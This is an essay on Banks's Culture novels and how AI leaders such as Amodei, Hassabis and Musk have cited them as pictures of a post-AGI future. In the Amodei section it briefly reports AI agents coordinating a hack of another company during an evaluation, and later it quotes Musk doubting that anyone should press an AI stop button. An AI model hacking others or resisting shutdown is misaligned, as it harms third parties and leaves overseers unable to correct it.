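# AI lab leaders on Iain M. Banks's Culture novels: Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis and others

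## Banks's Culture and the machines that run it

The Culture is a society in a series of science fiction novels by the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks (1954–2013). About thirty trillion people live in it, spread thinly across the galaxy, alongside intelligent machines. It has no money, no poverty and almost no formal law. The most intelligent machines, called Minds, run the ships and habitats, make most of the large decisions, and are generally kind to humans. Several leaders of AI companies have named these books when asked what a good future with AI would look like.

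Banks grew up in Scotland, studied English with philosophy and psychology at Stirling University, and took jobs that left him time to write (hospital porter, law firm clerk) until *The Wasp Factory* made his name in 1984. He published literary fiction as Iain Banks and science fiction as Iain M. Banks. The Culture series ran from *Consider Phlebas* in 1987 to *The Hydrogen Sonata* in 2012, the year before he died of cancer. The *Biography* on his official website counts nine Culture books. *The Culture of 'The Culture'*, Norman's doctoral thesis on the series, lists ten, including the short-fiction collection *The State of the Art*. The books share a setting more than a plot, and most stand alone.

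Banks's essay *A Few Notes on the Culture* (1994) is the best guide to how the society works. The novelist Ken MacLeod posted it to an internet newsgroup on Banks's behalf. It begins with a reminder that the Culture doesn't really exist.

### Life without money

Seven or eight humanoid species formed the Culture about nine thousand years before the time of the stories, when ships and space habitats broke away from the states and companies that had owned them. Banks, a socialist, thought this was likely to happen to any civilisation that moved into space, and summarised the result as "socialism within, anarchy without". The people on board depend on one another and on their machinery to stay alive. A self-sufficient ship is also much harder to hold than a rebellious town, which an army can surround, and blowing up the ship destroys its value to its owners.

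Most citizens now live on Orbitals, rings about three million kilometres across that orbit a star and spin to produce gravity and a day-night cycle. A finished Orbital might hold fifty billion people. The factories and fast transport are underneath, so the surface can look like countryside.

Goods are so plentiful in the Culture that nobody has to work or pay for them, a condition usually called post-scarcity. Manufacturing is done by machines too simple to be conscious. The Culture's AIs regard these machines as glorified calculators, no more exploited than an insect that pollinates a fruit tree. Humans and conscious machines who enjoy supervising can still do some of it, and the Culture can adjust how much supervision its factories need to suit the number who want to take part, because Banks thought people hate to feel useless as well as exploited.

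Some things are still scarce in the Culture. In *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* (The New Atlantis, 2009), the critic Alan Jacobs pointed to an episode in *Look to Windward* (2000) in which a celebrated composer is about to present a new work in a stadium with too few seats. Anyone could attend in a perfect simulation, but people want to be there in person, so they in effect reinvent money by trading favours for tickets. They invite people they can't stand to dinner, and some agree to go camping. The Culture has an abundance of anything a factory can make, but that doesn't include seats at a live performance or, as Jacobs noted, victories in games.

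Humans in the Culture normally live for three and a half to four centuries, most of that time with the body of someone in their mid-twenties. Genetic changes let them switch off pain, release drugs from their own glands at will, and change sex over about a year. Banks admitted that this was partly wish-fulfilment, but he also gave the sex changes a political use. If the society treated one sex worse, more people would change to the other, and the imbalance would be visible. Most people still choose to die eventually, and think it bad manners to pretend that death is unnatural. Others choose immortality, or go into storage and wake when something interesting is happening.

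The Culture relies on manners instead of laws. Someone who behaves badly stops getting invited to parties and may find sarcastic anonymous articles about themselves on the information network. A murderer is offered treatment and gets a "slap-drone", a machine that follows them for life to make sure they never kill again. People who crave power over others mostly get very complicated games to play instead.

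### What humans decide, and what the Minds decide

Politics in the Culture consists of referendums. Anyone can propose one on any subject at any time. Every citizen, including machines, has one vote, and only those affected by a local question vote on it. When the Culture faced war with the Idirans, an alien species bent on religious conquest, its ships and habitats voted separately on whether to fight. The minority that opposed war declared itself neutral and split off, and much of it never fully rejoined.

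On an Orbital, decisions are usually carried out by the Hub, the controlling machine at the centre of the ring, while humans take turns as something like liaison officers. On a ship there is less to vote about. Passengers might ask for a detour to watch a supernova, or for more parkland, and Banks wrote that even the most arrogant ships "at least pretend to listen". Humans in the Culture can vote and live more or less as they please, but they have almost no way to hold power over anyone else.

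The gap in ability explains most of this. A Mind controls its ship as a brain controls a body, and it needs no crew. Banks told Conyers (2011, *In conversation with David Conyers*) that a human captain giving orders to such a ship would be as comical as a flea bossing a human about. A Hub Mind handles transport, manufacturing and communications for billions of people at once. According to Jacobs, it also monitors every inhabitant to make sure they are content, although people can tell it to stop listening to their conversations and it appears to comply, at least for a while. The Culture also has drones, floating robots with roughly human intelligence and the same rights as humans.

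The narrator of *Consider Phlebas* says the Culture bet long ago on the machine brain over the human one. This left the humans free for what mattered to them, such as games, romance, dead languages and climbing mountains without a safety harness. People still make art because they enjoy it, knowing that almost any Mind could do it better.

Banks wrote in the essay that humans on a starship have a status "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". He repeated the phrase to Conyers seventeen years later, but added that humans give the Minds "a reason to live and something to do".

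That addition is most of his answer to why beings so far above humans would bother with them. The rest is how the Minds are made. Other AIs design them, within broad limits, to want to live, to want experience and understanding, and to enjoy their own thinking. Banks argued that a machine with those tastes would find a varied galaxy far more interesting than a uniform one. He thought a real AI would consider it mad and, worse, boring to turn the whole universe into copies of itself, as machines do in a familiar science fiction nightmare. The Minds also have feelings. In *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series*, Fetlińska (2018) compared them with the humans in three of the novels and listed highly developed emotion among the traits they share.

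This explanation is thin. It gives a curious machine a reason to keep humans around, perhaps to study them, but Banks mostly stipulates that the machine will also be good to them. He allowed that real AIs might refuse to have anything to do with people, and suggested only that the design of their software might help. A few of the Culture's own AIs turn out badly, and they can choose between redesign with their cooperation, a more limited role, and supervised exile. He never said how anyone got the others to turn out so well. AI researchers call this problem alignment, meaning how to make an AI system pursue the goals and values that people intend. Banks wasn't much interested in it. He told Jude Roberts (2014), who interviewed him in 2010 for a doctorate on the Culture, that debates about what AI would be like were "jumping the gun", though probably still worth having. He told Conyers that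 the Culture was "more of a symbol, not a blueprint".

### Special Circumstances

According to an appendix to *Consider Phlebas*, the one desire the Culture cannot satisfy from within itself is "the urge not to feel useless", so it does good works elsewhere. A branch called Contact deals with other civilisations. Within Contact, a covert service called Special Circumstances manipulates other societies for what it judges to be their good. It lies, spies, hires mercenaries, and sometimes kills.

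Banks told Roberts that he invented the Culture in the 1970s, while planning *Use of Weapons* (published in 1990). He wanted the novel's hero, a gifted and damaged soldier named Cheradenine Zakalwe, to fight for the good side, so he created a decent society willing to employ such a man for its "dirty but justified work". To justify that work, the Culture had to be able to prove statistically that its interference generally did more good than harm.

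*Look to Windward* is about a case where the statistics failed. Contact concludes that a rigid caste system is holding back the Chelgrians, a species descended from predators, and secretly builds up an egalitarian movement among them. Billions die in the resulting civil war, and the Culture then admits its role. Jacobs wondered how the Minds could have failed to see it coming. He guessed that they are good at predicting people who speak their language and live in their care, and much worse with everyone else. Roberts asked Banks whether the episode showed that the statistical approach was flawed. Banks said it didn't, because nobody gets it right every time, and the failure goes into the statistics and makes later interventions more cautious. That is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't help the Chelgrians, who were never consulted.

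The service also behaves badly when it is angry. Near the end of the same novel, the Culture sends a shape-changing "terror weapon" after a Chelgrian who had worked against it. The weapon tortures him to death, although no one else is there to be frightened by it.

The agents have no good reply to this. In *Use of Weapons*, one of them, Diziet Sma, tells Zakalwe that her service operates in "the moral equivalent of black holes", where the ordinary rules of right and wrong break down. When he answers that some people might see this as an excuse for bad behaviour, she shrugs and says that perhaps they would be right.

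Banks wasn't consistent about it either. In the same year that he talked to Roberts about justified dirty work, he told the magazine SFX, in an interview reprinted as *From The Archives*, that he did not accept that anyone ever has to do bad things to achieve good ones. He cited the men who ran the gulags, many of whom had thought at first that they were building a better society. He wished the Culture lived by that principle but conceded that it doesn't. Jacobs had read him as a plain utilitarian who would accept some suffering for a great deal of contentment. The novels allow that reading, but it is hard to reconcile with what Banks told SFX. He took a position somewhere in between in Time's *Iain Banks*, an interview about the novel *Matter* (2008). He said there that bad things can happen in any unequal encounter, and that the stronger side is responsible for limiting injuries, above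 all to the weaker one.

### Doubts inside the books

Readers usually meet the Culture through somebody who dislikes it, works on its fringes or doesn't quite fit in. Banks told io9 that most of what happens in the Culture is "boringly peaceful" and that books that only praised it would bore people, so a sceptic or an enemy added some tension. Spufford (2013), in *Iain M Banks’ Universe*, an appreciation published the day after Banks died, thought that having a utopia offstage also made readers question cruelties they might otherwise have shrugged off.

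Bora Horza Gobuchul, the main character of *Consider Phlebas*, is the most hostile of these witnesses. He is a spy who can change his appearance, and he works for the Idirans in their war against the Culture. He does not share their religion and knows how many people they kill, but he prefers them because they are living creatures and the Minds are not. "You're ruled by your machines. You're an evolutionary dead end," he tells a captured agent of Special Circumstances, in a scene that Karin Kross discussed in Reactor's *The Culture Reread* (2018). He expects the Minds to notice one day how wasteful and inefficient their humans are. Because this was the first Culture novel, its original readers had no particular reason to distrust him and would not have guessed at the start that he was a mercenary on the wrong side, as The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Banks, Iain M* describes him.

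Part of Horza's case holds up rather well. In the essay he wrote seven years later, Banks described machines carrying out most public decisions and used the word "pets" himself. Horza's prediction has held up less well. Jacobs, writing when there were seven novels, said that no Mind ever harms a person, which can only mean a person inside the Culture, given what happened to the Chelgrians.

Banks let his characters argue against the Culture, but he was not persuaded. When Time asked whether he considered the Culture a utopia and whether he would live there, he answered, "Good grief yes, to both!" He told Roberts that his books probably endorsed the Culture's point of view too much.

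People in the AI industry who have since cited those books include Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis and xAI founder Elon Musk.

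## Dario Amodei: the Culture's values as a winning strategy

Dario Amodei brought up the Culture at the end of *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), a long essay about what might go right with AI. He argued that AI systems smarter than Nobel Prize winners, running in millions of copies, could within five to ten years defeat most diseases, lift billions of people out of poverty and help renew liberal democracy. He was much more confident in his medical predictions than his political ones, and he thought all of it would take a lot of effort.

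### The argument

Amodei's example is *The Player of Games* (1988), the second Culture novel. A citizen of the Culture travels to a repressive, militaristic empire that picks its leaders through a contest at a battle game so complex that the way people play tends to reveal their politics and philosophy. The visitor beats the emperor. Amodei concludes that the Culture's values are a winning strategy, even in a game designed by a society that believes in the survival of the fittest. He describes the Culture's principles as "not unlike those I've laid out here".

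Amodei thinks these values win because they are "the sum of a million small decisions", each with an obvious moral force that pulls people onto the same side. It is easy to agree that children shouldn't die of a preventable disease, and a short step from there to wanting the same for everyone's children and working together to achieve it. Most people also agree that those who attack others needlessly should be punished, which soon leads to the idea that punishment should be consistent. Amodei expects the basic intuitions of fairness, cooperation, curiosity and autonomy to lead to the rule of law, democracy and Enlightenment values, and he thinks destructive impulses don't build on one another in the same way. In his view, humanity was already heading toward these values, at least "as a statistical tendency", and AI lets it get there sooner.

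That is an odd conclusion to draw from Banks, whose Culture has little law and leaves the big decisions to Minds. Earlier in the same essay, Amodei doubts that governments will or should hand their economic policy to an AI, and says he isn't proposing to replace judges. He seems to have adopted the Culture's moral intuitions but not its system of government.

He names two parallels. One is the "arc of the moral universe", which Martin Luther King Jr. said bends toward justice. The other is "a well-known post" by the blogger Scott Alexander, whose thesis, in Amodei's words, is that competition is self-defeating and tends to lead to a compassionate, cooperative society. Amodei doesn't give the title, but he probably means "The Goddess of Everything Else" (2015). In that fable, one goddess orders living things to kill, consume, multiply and conquer, and her rival keeps showing them they will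 do better by joining together.

The description doesn't fit Alexander's more famous essay on competition, "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), which comes close to the opposite view. In *Help peer*, Goedecke summarises its argument as being that everyone would gain from cooperating, but each has a reason to defect, so competition leaves them all worse off, and the only lasting escape is a single power strong enough to stop them. Goedecke thinks Amodei's future could fall into this trap, because it contains millions of separate AI agents and intelligence doesn't remove a reason to defect. He quotes the private reasoning of an OpenAI agent, one of a group that had coordinated a hack of another company during an internal evaluation. The agent considered helping another agent, noted that its own task wouldn't benefit, and then thought of a way that it might. This is one line from one incident, but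 the AI that Amodei is counting on to speed up humanity's progress towards cooperation may have no special talent for cooperating.

In *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, Boucher and McAvan (2026) write that Amodei thinks the Culture's values win because AI is used to "short-circuit competition and violence" while speeding up the shift to democracy and the rule of law. They are right about the acceleration, but Amodei doesn't argue that AI short-circuits competition. He argues that the values win by competing and were already winning before AI. They also quote him as saying that the novels exemplify "principles laid out here", omitting his qualifier "not unlike". In their account, Amodei relies on machines to end human conflict, but he wrote in the same essay that he saw no strong reason to expect this.

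### How Gurgeh came to play

Amodei leaves out most of the novel's plot, and the missing parts make it a different story.

Jernau Morat Gurgeh is one of the Culture's greatest game players, and he is bored. Special Circumstances, the Culture's covert service, wants to send him on a long journey, but he hesitates. Then a gifted young player gives him a hard match in public. Mawhrin-Skel, a drone that Special Circumstances threw out for its unstable personality, offers to help him cheat to get a perfect win that nobody has managed before. He accepts but still misses it. The drone has recorded everything and blackmails him into taking the job and asking for its reinstatement.

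During the two-year journey to the Empire of Azad, the ship's Mind teaches him the game, which is also called Azad, a word that means roughly "machine" or "system". About 12,000 players enter the main tournament, held about every six years. They build up their forces in card games and other minor contests, then fight on three boards large enough to walk around on. Some of the pieces are genetically engineered and change form during play. The winner becomes emperor, and the other players' results decide their careers. Anyone can enter in theory, but the elite controls access to the training, so the game mostly keeps the elite in power.

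Gurgeh keeps winning, and officials try to stop him with bribery, blackmail and murder. When he plays a judge in a match whose loser faces castration, the drone escorting him, Flere-Imsaho, shows him the secret television channels on which the empire's rulers watch live torture and killing. He loses his qualms and beats the judge. His play becomes more callous the longer he speaks the empire's language. By the final, the authorities are broadcasting fake matches to the public and have made him announce on camera that he is giving up.

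Gurgeh meets the emperor, Nicosar, on a planet where fire periodically sweeps across the land. Gurgeh's play has come to resemble the Culture, and it disgusts the emperor, who tells him, "you treat this battle-game like some filthy dance". Facing defeat, Nicosar sets the board alight, orders his guards to kill everyone in the room and attacks Gurgeh with a sword. The drone Flere-Imsaho turns out to be a military machine in disguise. Nicosar dies when it deflects a shot from his own weapon, and the drone later refuses to say whether this was an accident.

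Gurgeh only then learns what purpose he served. The night before the end of the final, the drone had told Nicosar that Gurgeh was playing for the Culture in earnest, and that if the emperor lost, the Culture would take over his empire by force. Special Circumstances wanted Nicosar to abandon the rules and so discredit the game that held the empire together. He did, and the empire fell apart without an invasion. Gurgeh goes home without finding out that Flere-Imsaho and Mawhrin-Skel are the same drone, which has also been narrating the book.

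In *The State at Play*, Horová (2022) calls Gurgeh a pawn and the Culture's policy an unethical game in which the ends justify the means. She also asks whether the plot helped the Azadians, since the Culture, in the novel's words, "didn't even bother" to step in after the empire collapsed.

Others support Amodei's reading. Walter (2015) read *The Player of Games* as a powerful argument for peace as the ultimate strategy. The strongest support comes from Banks himself, who explained in remarks on the official website that Gurgeh lets the emperor take him over on the board, knowing that his own values will then take over the empire, much as Rome absorbed its invaders. In terms of the game, Banks said, "the Culture's ethos is better than the Empire's".

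But Banks also said there that he had changed the story. In his first draft, from 1980, Gurgeh left the Culture only because he was bored. Nobody blackmailed him, and there was no surprise ending. Amodei's summary describes that draft well, but Banks called the rewritten version "much more complex and darker".

Amodei could answer that Special Circumstances explains how Gurgeh came to play the game, not why he won. That seems right, but Gurgeh was also one of the Culture's best players and had a Mind as a tutor, so his win is poor evidence for the merits of cooperation. Banks also decided who would win. Away from the board, the empire fell to a stronger power that blackmailed its own citizen and threatened an emperor with invasion. Amodei lists autonomy among the intuitions behind the Culture's success, but the Culture's agents ignored Gurgeh's autonomy.

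### Why the better values need a head start

Amodei is much gloomier in his section on peace and governance than in his ending. He recalls that people at the start of the twentieth century thought they had put war behind them, and that American policymakers twenty years ago expected trade to liberalise China. He expects AI to improve health almost by its nature, but sees no strong reason for it to favour democracy or peace, because a conflict has two sides and AI can help both. If anything, he worries that it will help autocrats by improving propaganda and surveillance. He calls the triumph of liberal democracy "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely".

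His proposed remedy is an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure the AI supply chain, scale up AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of the benefits to countries that supported it. Eventually the holdouts would be better off giving up the competition than fighting a stronger enemy. Amodei hopes this could lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand. He is more optimistic about what could follow, and imagines every dissident carrying an AI as good at undermining dictators as Srđa Popović, who helped to topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia.

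This is hard to reconcile with the ending. If fairness and cooperation beat ruthlessness even in a game designed to reward it, it is unclear why their success should depend on a lead in chips.

Amodei's best reply is that a tendency that holds over centuries leaves room for terrible decades, and an autocrat with powerful AI might be able to make one permanent. Nicosar had already lost the game when he tried to burn everyone in the castle. On this view, the coalition protects the contest long enough for the better values to win. This position is reasonable but more modest than "a winning strategy" suggests, because the values win only if the people who hold them are already stronger. It is also closer to the actual plot of *The Player of Games*, in which the kinder society has overwhelming force in reserve all along.

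### Heath's contagious Culture

The philosopher Joseph Heath agrees that the Culture wins, but for less flattering reasons. In *Why the Culture Wins* (2017), he starts with a friend's comparison of the Culture to the street dogs of Thailand. She told him that dogs of any breed, once released, revert to a universal dog within a couple of generations. She thought of the Culture as the form all cultures end up in.

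Heath argues that cultures used to spread because they worked. People imitated the Romans because Roman ways had sustained an enormous empire, and Chinese culture spread with the bureaucracy it supported. Heath thinks this advantage is fading, because nearly every country has accepted a market economy and a bureaucratic state, which solve many of the practical problems of living together almost mechanically. That leaves cultures to compete on how contagious they are. He borrows Richard Dawkins's idea of the meme, a piece of culture that is copied much as a gene is and, like a chain letter, may do its host no good. In Banks's future, technology has solved all the practical problems, so the culture that spreads best wins.

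The Culture's endless parties, built-in drug glands and freedom from work are an obvious part of its appeal. Heath explains the rest through Contact, the branch that deals with other civilisations. People who can choose anything, and don't have to do anything, struggle to find a choice that matters. Heath argues that liberal societies often solve this by spreading their freedom to others, and that the Culture does the same through Contact's good works. Its citizens believe they are helping the good side to win, but an outsider would see them turning every society they meet into a copy of their own. Heath compares the Culture to the Borg, the *Star Trek* cyborgs who assimilate everyone they encounter, except that Banks tricks the reader into sympathising with the Culture. He thinks this is most obvious in *The Player of Games*.

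If Heath is right, the Culture's success is very weak evidence that its values are good. Amodei says that these values pull everyone onto the same side and attributes this to their moral force, but bad values would also pull people in if they were catching enough. Heath also treats Azad as an extreme case, an empire so dependent on one cultural practice that a single defeat destroys it, and real autocracies don't have a weakness that is so easy to exploit.

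Amodei can reasonably answer the main charge by saying that values can spread because they are good. Parents who want their children to survive aren't being tricked, and Heath concedes that most readers find Contact's mission intuitively right. Heath's theory also describes a society with no practical problems left, whereas Amodei is writing about a world that still has malaria. A country that helps eliminate the disease may attract imitators for much the same reason that Rome did.

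This answer is weaker for harder questions, such as Heath's example of whether intelligent machines should count as persons. The Culture, which is run by machines, has firm views on this. Heath quotes Beychae, a character in *Use of Weapons*, who suspects the Culture of believing that machines should run every civilisation and adds, "Fewer people want that." It is hard to see how small, obvious moral decisions would lead to machine rule.

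### Breaking his own rule

Amodei knew that Banks was an awkward choice. Near the start of *Machines of Loving Grace*, he lists "sci-fi" baggage as one of four reasons he has said so little about AI's benefits. He writes that talk of uploaded minds and space exploration makes people take the subject less seriously and brings in unstated assumptions about what kind of future is desirable. This is partly why he avoids the term AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI able to do nearly all the intellectual work that humans can do). In a footnote to the Banks passage, he admits that "I am breaking my own rule", but says there are few other sources of expansive thought experiments about the future. He also regrets that science fiction is so closely tied to a narrow subculture.

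His warning about smuggled assumptions applies well to the passage itself. Readers who don't know that the novel's plot involves blackmail will picture a kind society winning a fair game.

He did something similar in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), a companion essay about the risks. He complains that some of the least sensible voices on AI risk in 2023 and 2024 used language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction". Yet he opens with a scene from the film of Carl Sagan's novel *Contact*, which is unrelated to Banks's Contact. A panel asks an astronomer what single question she would put to an alien civilisation. She says she would ask how they survived their "technological adolescence" without destroying themselves, and Amodei wishes that humanity had their answer. He titled his first section on risks "I'm sorry, Dave", a line spoken by the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.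 He also worries that AI models train on many stories in which machines rebel, and might come to expect the same of themselves.

Banks doesn't appear in the essay's opening pages, and his novels wouldn't have helped much with the astronomer's question, because the Culture got through its adolescence thousands of years before they take place.

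## Demis Hassabis, Elon Musk and others: the Culture as a picture of life after AGI

Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk have mostly recommended the Culture novels as a picture of what life could be like once AGI exists, whereas Amodei built an argument on one of them. Their remarks are short and scattered across social media posts and interviews, and people who repeat them have sometimes embellished them.

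### Hassabis and the cheat code

Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, now Google's AI lab, and was its chief executive when he made his known remarks about Banks. In the earliest, an April 2018 post on Twitter (now X), he called the series "brilliant". He had read *Consider Phlebas* while programming *Theme Park*, a 1994 computer game about running an amusement park, and the game's cheat code was "Horza". He also said he was "excited for this", probably meaning the planned television version of the novel. Amazon had announced that year that it had the rights, according to HILOBROW's *Diamond Age 75 (12)* (2019).

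Horza is a spy who fights against the Culture because he can't stand a society run by machines. Nothing suggests that Hassabis, who was a teenage programmer when he read and liked the book, agreed with him. Hassabis read it well over a decade before he helped to start DeepMind, so it could have shaped his ambitions, but a post about a cheat code doesn't show that it did.

Boucher and McAvan quote Hassabis, from DeepMind's own podcast, as describing the series as a view of things "after humanity has built AI and co-exists with it". They date the interview to 2020, but DeepMind's *The Podcast* (2019) gives 17 September 2019. Hassabis may not have said the line aloud, since it would fit just as well in the further reading in DeepMind's published notes to the episode. It also describes the books loosely, because the Culture isn't humanity's future. In *The State of the Art*, its agents visit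 Earth in the 1970s and decide to leave it alone.

Hassabis's strongest endorsement is that the Culture is "the best picture of a post-AGI future". Boucher and McAvan, who quote the phrase, cite the 2018 post and an interview with the New York Times podcaster Ezra Klein from 11 July 2023. The phrase isn't in the post, so it presumably comes from the interview, as does their report that he found the series "formative". They trimmed a quotation from Amodei, so they may have slightly changed the wording here too.

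Read literally, the remark only compares the Culture with other pictures of the future, so Hassabis could think it the best available without thinking it likely. There are few others to choose from, as Amodei complained when he excused his own use of Banks. In interviews in 2025, Hassabis described a future of abundance and space travel, which sounds a lot like the Culture. But plenty of science fiction has both, so the overlap is weak evidence that he got the idea from Banks.

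One large difference between that picture and Hassabis's own position is that the Culture began by breaking away from its owners, whereas Google owns DeepMind. When Hassabis joined Google, he got a promise that nobody would use DeepMind's AI for military purposes. Ten years later the promise no longer held, and Google was selling the American and Israeli militaries services that included DeepMind's AI, according to TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*.

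### Musk's reading advice

Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX and founded the AI company xAI, has been promoting the novels for longer than most. SpaceX lands rocket boosters on uncrewed barges at sea. As Vice's *Why Are Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg Reading Utopian Sci-Fi?* noted, he named two of the barges *Just Read the Instructions* and *Of Course I Still Love You*, after sentient spacecraft in the books. Boucher and McAvan call the barges rockets and trace their names to *Excession* (1996), but both names come from *The Player of Games*. The office that manages Musk's fortune does take its name from *Excession*.

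In June 2018 Musk described himself on Twitter as "a utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks". Carroll starts from this post in *Elon Musk Just Doesn’t Understand the Sci-Fi Visions of Iain M. Banks*, and is one of several critics who think Musk has misread Banks's politics. In December 2019 Musk recommended reading *The Player of Games* and *Surface Detail*, a 2010 novel about a war over artificial hells, before *Excession*.

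These references had little to do with forecasting until November 2023, when Musk talked in public with the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, after the UK's AI Safety Summit. According to the transcript in Skeptic, Musk said that a point would come when "no job is needed", although people could still work for personal satisfaction, and that they would receive a "universal high income" instead of a basic one. He compared AI to a genie that grants unlimited wishes, admitted that stories about genies don't usually end well, and asked how people would find meaning if they could have anything. He then recommended the Culture books as "definitely, by far, the best envisioning of an AI future".

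Musk partly answered his own question about meaning by saying that people still race each other at the Olympics, although machines are faster. Banks gave much the same answer in the novels.

On 19 November 2025, at the US-Saudi Investment Forum in Washington, Musk recommended Banks's books to anyone who wanted a sense of "a probable positive AI future", Gizmodo reported. He noted that money doesn't exist in those books, and guessed that money would stop being relevant "at some point in the future" if AI and robotics kept improving.

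According to Fox Business' *Elon Musk predicts work will be 'optional' in coming decades*, Musk added that getting there would take a lot of work. Fortune (2026) noted that at a 2024 technology conference he had also promised a universal high income without explaining how it would work.

### The Economist interview

Musk gave his fullest account in July 2026, when Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist, interviewed him at a Tesla factory in Texas. In *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), he predicted that AI would exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years. He also said, "Money won't matter in 2036." Eight months earlier, he had predicted only that this would happen "at some point in the future".

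He reasoned that people want money only for what it buys, so they won't need it once robots and AI provide more goods and services than anyone could consume. He compared work in that future to growing vegetables, where the shop has better tomatoes but it is a nice touch when a friend serves you some from the garden.

This works for things that robots can make more of, such as tomatoes, but not for things they can't, such as a house in a particular street. Banks knew this, and even in his Culture, people in effect reinvent money when concert seats run short. If that can happen in a society thousands of years more advanced than ours, money seems unlikely to disappear by 2036.

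Beddoes kept asking how people would live after losing their jobs, and suggested that Musk was heading for a revolution. He agreed that the transition would be bumpy, and pointed out that "computer" was once a job title for people who did calculations. He then recommended Banks to anyone who wanted "a sense of what the future will be like". Beddoes replied that she was reading *Excession* because of him and didn't find that future very appealing, since the humans had no agency. "They have agency," Musk said. She said they had very little compared with the Minds, and he answered, "In their small way." They disagreed briefly about whether Banks was a socialist before she changed the subject.

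The exchange about Banks lasted about half a minute. In *Elon's Favorite Sci-Fi Prophet Was Wrong*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) wrote that Musk had openly admitted taking his ideas about AI's effects "straight from the novelist". Musk called the books the best vision of an AI future he had read, but he didn't say he took his ideas from them. The predictions that Ferguson quotes, about abundance, money and gardening, come from earlier in the interview, before he or the interviewer had mentioned Banks. The novels may well have influenced Musk, given how long he has been naming things after them.

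Beddoes granted that the world could end up like the Culture, but she worried about the transition. Musk proposed that the Treasury send people cheques. When she objected that this would cause inflation, he answered that prices depend on the ratio of money to goods and services. If output rose by 1,000 percent, to eleven times its current level, while the government multiplied the money supply by five, average prices would fall by about 55 percent, provided money changed hands at the same rate as before. He therefore expects deflation to be the problem.

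The arithmetic is right if output does grow that much. But average prices can fall while land prices rise, and people living on government cheques still have to pay rent. The cheques also help only if they start when the jobs disappear, which could be well before the extra goods arrive.

Banks offers little help with how to reach a society like the Culture. DatacenterDynamics had complained after the Sunak conversation that his novels put people in a near-utopia without suggesting how society got there from capitalism. That is slightly unfair, because Banks did explain how the Culture broke away from its owners. But he was writing about people who already lived in self-sufficient spaceships, whose situation was very different from that of people at risk of losing an office job.

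### Pets, chimpanzees and extinction

Musk told The Economist that it would be "an exercise in vanity" to think he could control an AI vastly smarter than himself. Beddoes asked whether he was sure that humans would no longer be in control in ten years. He said he thought human control was unlikely, because the gap between AI and humans would be much greater than the gap between humans and chimpanzees, and nobody would expect chimpanzees to be in charge. The title of a shorter Economist video, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), states that humans will no longer be in control, which is a bit stronger than what he said.

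Musk hopes AI will have good values and want people to be happy. He thinks the most important safeguard is to make it curious and "maximally truth-seeking", and that such an AI would foster humanity. Banks had a similar idea about his Minds, which are curious by design.

Musk's own comparison with chimpanzees shows the problem with relying on curiosity. Humans are very curious about chimpanzees, but have kept them in zoos, experimented on them and cut down their forests. A superintelligence might keep some humans around out of curiosity, but it would also need to care about them to treat them well.

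Beddoes also reminded him of a remark from about ten years earlier that AI might, at best, leave humans as pet Labradors. The remark was a warning at the time, but he now replied, "Well, Labradors are pretty happy creatures." Banks, who had also used the word "pets", said he would happily live in the Culture.

Banks could decide that his fictional machines were kind, but Musk still saw a risk from real ones. The year before, he had put the chance that robots would wipe out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. Beddoes asked him twice whether he still believed this. He said the risk was "not zero" but gave no new figure, and said life was all about the journey because the universe would eventually end in heat death. She asked if he would board one of his own rockets at those odds. "Yes, but let's say you can't do anything about it," he said. He didn't think he could stop AI if he wanted to, and he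 doubted that anyone should press a stop button if there were one, because the most likely outcome was abundance for all. Later he said his mood about AI could swing from exhilaration to terror within a day.

He suggested that the leading labs hold a call about safety every week or two, and give competitors a week or two to test each new model before its release. If a company refused to fix something dangerous, the others would tell the government. Rival companies have the expertise to find faults and an incentive to report them. These measures are modest compared with the risk of extinction he had just mentioned, but they are more useful than anything in the novels, because the Culture had solved the safety problem long before the books begin.

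### Zuckerberg, Bezos and Altman

The other well-known figures have said much less. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, now Meta, chose *The Player of Games* in 2015 for "A Year of Books", his public reading list. Jeff Bezos called Banks "a huge personal favourite" while discussing Amazon's planned Culture series. The playwright Dennis Kelly was going to adapt *Consider Phlebas*, according to HILOBROW, but the project fell through in 2020. Zuckerberg and Bezos evidently liked the books, but neither mentioned in these remarks what he expects from AI.

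Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is a doubtful addition to the list. In their abstract, Boucher and McAvan include him among those whose "declared reading preference" is Banks, but they never quote such a declaration. In the article they say only that commentators regularly associate OpenAI's vision with the Culture, which doesn't show that Altman has read the novels. Fortune noted that his ideas about income in a world where work is unnecessary resemble Musk's, but people can reach those ideas by worrying about jobs, without reading Banks.

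### Ferguson's objection

Ferguson thinks that anyone who wants to understand AI must read the Culture novels, and he doesn't much like them. His main complaint is that the contrast between the attractive Culture and its fascistic enemies is cartoonish, and he hears too much Scottish sarcasm in the dialogue. But he sees a deeper problem in the science, which he thinks makes no sense. He lists four assumptions behind Banks's universe:

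- AI produces limitless material abundance.
- The AI's priorities are aligned with those of many human and humanoid species.
- Travel between galaxies is possible.
- Many forms of life can establish civilisations across the universe.

He sets aside space travel and alien life, which he suspects would require breaking the laws of physics. He calls the assumptions about abundance and alignment "very unlikely" and expects messy, unintended consequences instead of a utopia.

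Life in the Culture doesn't require "limitless" abundance. Concert seats run out in the novels, but citizens still have what they need. For people to live as they do, machines would have to produce enough that nobody needed a wage, and everyone would have to get a share. AI might produce enough, but that wouldn't determine how the output was shared. Banks thought that life in space would push people towards socialism, while Musk is counting on the Treasury to distribute the wealth. Ferguson's list leaves out distribution, although it may be harder to achieve than higher output.

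His point about alignment is much stronger. Banks mostly stipulated that the Minds would be kind, and even they helped start the Chelgrian civil war. The assumption about abundance also depends on alignment. Machines that could make everything humans want could also ignore what humans want, and if they did, it wouldn't matter to us how productive they were.

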